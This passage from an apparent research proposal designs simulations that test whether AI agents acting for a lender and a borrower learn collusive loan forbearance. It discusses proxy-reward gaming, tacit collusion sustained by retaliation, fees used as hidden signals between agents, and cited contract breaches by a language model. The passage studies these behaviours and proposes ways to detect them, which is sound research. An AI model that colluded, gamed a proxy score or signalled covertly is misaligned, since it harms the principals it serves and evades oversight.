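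| True reward | What the lender's shareholders finally receive | What the borrower's shareholders finally receive |

Enforcement here means demanding a partial repayment, which forces the company to sell its weakest business. This is milder than seizing the collateral, and it lets the two agents keep dealing with each other. A failing company that gets waivers eventually runs out of cash, usually 4 to 12 quarters after the first waiver.

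The relationship has a 2% chance of ending each quarter, and the agents never know which quarter will be the last. An announced end can change behaviour. In one of Xie and colleagues' games, with ten announced rounds, the model Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated in the first nine and defected in the tenth.

The lender's agent can face 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 48 situations, with two actions in each, so it has 96 values to learn. The pricing agents in the 2020 duopoly had 3,375. The same two agents would handle one company after another, so they would accumulate millions of quarters of experience together.

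A separate program should keep the accounts, as in Fu and colleagues' simulation. Their agents only submit decisions, while the program moves the money, controls what each agent can see, and saves the state of the market every round so that researchers can replay it. For the loan market, the program would need separate accounts for the agents' scores and the principals' money. It should also record losses to outsiders, such as a bond investor who takes over a bad loan.

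### Three things to vary

The experiment would vary three things, which gives eight conditions:

- **Reward:** the agents train on either the proxy reward or the true one. In the true version, the simulator charges the expected loss as soon as the agent grants a waiver. A smaller side test would charge the loss only at default, to show how much of any leniency comes from delay.
- **Partner:** the same two agents stay together, or the experimenters reshuffle the pairs every 50 quarters, as in the persistent-partner pricing experiment.
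- **Visibility:** each agent either sees the other's last move or doesn't. Leaving the move out would halve the number of situations and speed up learning, so the simulator should replace it with a random move instead.

Leniency that depends on the threat of retaliation should appear only when partners are fixed and can see each other's moves. Leniency from spontaneous coupling also needs fixed partners but can arise when moves are hidden. If leniency arises only because the proxy reward favours waivers, it should appear with any partner and disappear under the true reward.

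### Keeping fees from becoming messages

The agents cannot send messages, but they could use payments to communicate. A fee of any whole number of cents up to $640,000 can take 64 million values, enough to carry about 26 bits, while a choice between waiving and enforcing a fee carries only one. The market should therefore have a single standard fee with a fixed payment date.

One variant could let the borrower's agent choose the size of the fee. The simulator would show the lender's agent the average fee instead of the real one, without changing the money in the accounts. If the waiver rate changed, the lender's agent had been using the fee's size as information.

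Even letting agents pay each other a standard fee changes what they learn. In *History Matters* (2026), two Q-learners took turns deciding whether to help each other at a small loss to themselves. After 5,000 training episodes, neither helped. When they could also transfer money, each learned to pay for help and to help when paid.

Two loan agents could learn to trade waivers for fees. To test for this, a control arm would still pay the fee to the lender's shareholders but exclude it from the lending agent's score. If the leniency disappeared in that arm, the fee was its cause.

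### Measuring excess forbearance

Since many waivers are worth granting, the measure should be excess forbearance:

excess forbearance = actual waiver rate − waiver rate that is best for the two principals together in the same states

To find the best rate, the simulator copies the market at each breach, waives in one copy and enforces in the other, and runs both to the end many times. It should judge each breach only on what the lender's agent could see. Suppose a waiver gains the principals $20 million together if the company is sound and loses them $30 million if it is failing. Waiving is then right when the chance p that the company is sound satisfies

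20p > 30(1 − p), or p > 0.6

A waiver at p = 0.7 was a good decision even if that company later failed.

The difference in rates can hide mistakes that cancel out. If 60 of 100 breaches deserve a waiver, an agent that waives 40 of those and 20 of the others makes 40 wrong decisions but shows zero excess forbearance. The experiment should count both wrong waivers and wrong refusals. It should also report each principal's result separately, since one principal can lose more from excess forbearance than the other gains.

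To isolate the mutual part, the experimenters would run each condition four times: with both agents learning, only the lender's, only the borrower's, and neither. An agent that is not learning follows a fixed rule. The fixed lender waives small breaches and enforces large ones, and the fixed borrower always pays the fee and never retaliates. The mutual part is then

both − lender only − borrower only + neither

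Here is an invented example, in percentages of breaches:

| Who learns | Waiver rate | Best rate in the same states | Excess forbearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| Lender's agent only | 75 | 61 | 14 |
| Borrower's agent only | 63 | 58 | 5 |
| Both | 88 | 57 | 31 |

When both learn, the excess is 31 percentage points. Of these, 2 were there from the start, the lender's learning adds 12, and the borrower's adds 3. The mutual part is the 31 − 14 − 5 + 2 = 14 points that appear only when both learn. The fixed lender's waiver rate can still change, from 62 to 63 here, because a learning borrower brings it different cases.

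This measure is useful only if the waiver rate can rise noticeably. If the lender's agent waived 95% of breaches while learning alone, a learning borrower could raise the rate by at most 5 percentage points.

A positive result would also not prove that the agents were trading favours. In Affonso's marketplace, the platform and sellers did extra harm by learning together, without needing to reciprocate.

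### Testing a lenient pair

Suppose a pair of agents has settled into leniency. Four further tests would help to show what keeps it going.

In a **forced deviation** test, as in Tran and Yu's audit, the experimenters make the lender's agent enforce once in a copy of the market. They then compare the borrower's moves and the lender's total score with those in the original market. The comparison has to cover several quarters, because in the loan game a single quarter of retaliation lowers the lender's score by less than enforcing raised it.

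Enforcement also takes cash out of the company, so the borrower's agent might withhold the next fee because there is less money. A further copy should therefore impose an equal cash loss from another source, such as a tax bill, and only the difference between the two responses should count as retaliation.

A partner swap would pair each agent with a partner from a different training run. If the lender's agent keeps granting waivers to a partner that does not reciprocate, its leniency doesn't depend on a relationship.

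Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, found that Q-learners trained separately could earn less than competitive profits when they met without further learning. They also cite studies in which collusion faded after such a swap but returned after about 40,000 rounds. A lender with 10,000 loans would accumulate 40,000 loan-quarters of experience in a year. The experimenters should therefore measure leniency immediately after the swap, with learning switched off, and again after long further training.

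In a memory reset, the simulator replaces each agent's record of the last quarter with a false record of a fight, without changing what the agents have learned. A pair that relies on permanent retaliation would start fighting and never stop, while agents that ignore each other's moves would behave as before. For language models, experimenters would have to erase both private notes and correspondence, because deleting only part of the memory often failed to end the habit in Cahyono's save-and-branch runs.

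**Switch to true rewards.** The experimenters change the score of the lender's agent to its principal's true result and let it keep learning. If the proxy reward was sustaining the leniency, the leniency should eventually end, but perhaps not soon. In the loan game, an agent that expects permanent retaliation values a waiver at 60 and enforcement at 24. Under the true reward, each quarter of mutual leniency brings −2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no random experiments, the value of a waiver after n quarters is

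−40 + 100 × 0.995ⁿ

This falls below 24 only after about 90 quarters, or more than 22 years of a single loan. In a shorter test, researchers could mistake slow learning for a permanent habit.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Excess forbearance | Where it appears | After one forced enforcement | Principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Positive, mainly when both learn | Same partner, visible moves | The borrower's agent retaliates, and the lender's agent scores less overall | Both can lose |
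| Spontaneous coupling | Positive, mainly when both learn | Same partner, even with hidden moves | No retaliation, and the lender's agent scores more | Both can lose |
| One-sided gaming of a score | Positive when only one agent learns | Any partner, proxy reward | No retaliation, but the lender's agent scores less at once | Usually the lender loses |
| Efficient renegotiation | Near zero | Any condition | Retaliation is possible | Better off together than under enforcement |
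| Excess harshness | Negative | Any condition | Little change, since enforcement is already usual | Worse off together than with more waivers |

The simulator could also test for coupling by training the agents on what the action they did not take would have earned. This should end leniency that comes from coupling, but not leniency sustained by a working threat.

The hypothesis of collusive forbearance is most likely to hold when agents have proxy rewards, fixed partners and visible moves. If the mutual part were reliably below, say, 5 percentage points under those conditions, the hypothesis would fail for this market. It would also fail if the agents became lenient together but at least one principal was no worse off than under enforcement.

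A failure to converge is informative only if the market could have supported mutual leniency. Some pairs should therefore start with values that already favour it. If these pairs stay lenient and the others never become so, the agents can sustain mutual leniency but can't learn it from the other starting values. If even these pairs stop being lenient, the market couldn't support mutual leniency, so the experiment didn't test whether agents could learn it.

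Other pairs should start with pessimistic values, because Luo, Schoepflin and Wang found that pessimistic starting values reduced collusion among Q-learners.

### Penalising retaliation

If threats hold the leniency together, removing them should end it. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, developed a training method called CURB that does this for pricing agents. It subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward whenever the agent's behaviour depends on whether its rival has just defected:

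training reward = ordinary reward − λ × D

D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a borrower's agent exploits the lender 90% of the time after enforcement and 10% of the time after a waiver, D is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. With a penalty strength λ of 2, the agent loses 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points every quarter, even when it does not retaliate.

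Sivachandran and Paleja proved that a strong enough penalty leaves no resting point of learning in which two agents rely on punishment. Their formula first gives the smallest reaction that could support a pattern:

ε* = (1 − γ) × loss from being punished / range of possible rewards

In the loan game, permanent retaliation reduces the value of the relationship from 60 to 20, and rewards range from 0 to 5. At a discount factor γ of 0.95, ε* is 0.05 × 40 / 5 = 0.4. If the method never misjudges what counts as a defection, λ must exceed 5 / 0.4 = 12.5, which is 2.5 times the highest reward in the game.

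Much weaker penalties worked in their simulations. In the 2020 pricing duopoly, over 20 runs per condition, the full method with λ at 0.2 reduced the average profit gain from 0.88 to 0.003, on a scale where 1 is a firm's monopoly profit. The method had little effect with λ at 0.05, and with three sellers it needed a λ of 0.5.

The full method also includes "belief injection". Every 100 steps, the program gives each agent five invented experiences of undercutting its rival without being punished. The penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and belief injection alone hardly reduced it. In a forced-deviation test of agents trained with the penalty alone, the rival no longer responded to a price cut.

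Two agents that always charge the monopoly price, whatever the other does, incur no penalty. Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge this gap and add belief injection to address it. They leave open whether their signal would help against collusion that works in other ways.

The same gap would matter for loans. Two coupled agents that keep to waivers and fees without reacting to each other have a D of zero, so the penalty would not apply to them. This could happen, since Luo, Schoepflin and Wang found no credible threats between their trained pricing agents.

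Belief injection might still detect coupled agents, because it shows them what the untried action would earn. The loan experiment should therefore test the penalty and belief injection both separately and together.

Lending also creates a problem that pricing does not, because a lender's agent is supposed to react when a borrower moves cash out of the lender's reach. Penalising that reaction would weaken the discipline that covenants provide, so the experiment should penalise only the borrower's agent.

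That would be enough in the loan game, because the lender's agent always scores more by enforcing if the borrower's agent behaves the same way after a waiver as after enforcement. But it would also end useful forbearance that depends on the same threats. A real lender could not retrain its borrower's agent, so this arm would test the explanation, not a practical remedy.

### Adding language models and people

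Language models have behavioral tendencies before the experiment starts, so their results need a separate baseline. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as a customer, broke its contract without provocation in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. The models also responded to a partner's breach by breaching in return in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. A language-model borrower might therefore retaliate against forced enforcement in its first quarter. The experiment should count only retaliation above the level seen in newly matched pairs.

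The wording of instructions can also produce leniency. The debtor's instructions in *EQ-Negotiator* (2025) include "Always move closer to the creditor's last proposed timeline", so a quick agreement is weak evidence of what the model would do without that instruction. Instructions for the loan test should give only the rules and the score, and in half of the runs they should label the moves A and B instead of "waive" and "enforce".

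Every pair of agents should start with an empty record, because Luo, Schoepflin and Wang found that language-model agents with a more collusive history tended to return to collusion even after a partner had exploited them.

It would be useful to collect decisions as Fu and colleagues do, with agents stating a probability for each action and the simulator drawing the actual move. If a lender's agent raised its stated chance of waiving from 55% to 80% over ten quarters, the trend would be visible in the probabilities but could easily be missed in a few yes-or-no decisions. The language-model arm could also compare one lender with eight, to test whether fear of other lenders explains the harshness that Fu and colleagues found.

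Running the experiments with people would show whether the pattern is specific to software. Existing human comparisons are weak for this purpose because Wang and colleagues included only two professionals, and Xie and colleagues paid participants by the hour regardless of their scores.

The proposed arm would recruit 120 people with experience in lending or corporate finance and put them in fixed pairs for about 40 quarters. Half of the pairs would earn money according to the proxy reward and half according to the true reward. If excess forbearance had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across pairs, 30 pairs per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 points between the groups. The arm could therefore detect a large effect but not a subtle one, and it could not show what people would learn over millions of quarters.

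### How many runs, and what to fix beforehand

Each separately trained pair counts as one observation, because thousands of loans handled by the same pair all reflect the same training. The mutual part combines the results of four arms, so it is noisier than any one of them. If excess forbearance has a standard deviation of 6 points between runs in each arm, and the arms vary independently, the mutual part has a standard deviation of 12 points.

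For a 90% chance of detecting a mutual part of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs

(3.24 × 12 / 5)² ≈ 61 sets of four runs

That is 244 runs per condition and 1,952 across all eight conditions. With only 20 sets, the smallest effect the experiment could detect as reliably would be almost 9 points.

Computing power should not be an obstacle to experiments with simple learners. Sivachandran and Paleja completed 200 pricing runs of 3 million steps each in about two hours on a machine with 32 processor cores. At that speed, the main design would take about 20 hours, plus the time to replay each breach to find the best decision.

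The test for retaliation may need more runs than the main comparison. Arslan and colleagues accepted a roughly even chance of detecting retaliation in their test, and raising that chance to 90% takes about 2.7 times as many runs.

Before the first run that counts toward the results, the researchers should register the main condition, the 5-point threshold, the length of training and the code that calculates the best waiver rate. They should also commit to including pairs that never settle, because excluding them would make stable leniency look more common than it is. The researchers can then use the other conditions and tests to explain the main result without having dozens of chances to find a positive one.

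### What a simulation cannot show

Leniency in this market would show that learning agents can reach it under the chosen rules, but not how often real lenders use such rules. Researchers could vary the fees, recovery rates and discount factors to see where leniency appears, but finding it in 30% of the combinations would not make it 30% likely in practice. To estimate the real risk, they would need to know how lenders and borrowers score their agents.

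Matching the simulator to loan records would help only partly. The simulator could reproduce the 11% enforcement rate that Bird and colleagues estimated and the typical five renegotiations per loan, but many different markets could produce those figures.

The owners in the simulation also never replace their agents. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang let players choose among trained pricing strategies, and found that this greatly reduced collusion between Q-learners whose costs differed. A lender and a borrower differ even more, and here the pattern loses the owners money. A later version could let each owner choose a new agent every ten years. Owners who saw the final results would probably drop a lenient agent, while owners who saw only the quarterly score might select for leniency.

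The proposed market leaves out courts, rival lenders, and staff who override the software. A lender could test its agent in more realistic conditions by recording what it would have done while people keep making the decisions. This trial could show whether the agent is too lenient on its own. But the borrower's agent would respond only to the people's decisions, so the two agents could not develop mutual forbearance. Testing for that outside a simulator would require giving both agents real authority over at least some small loans.
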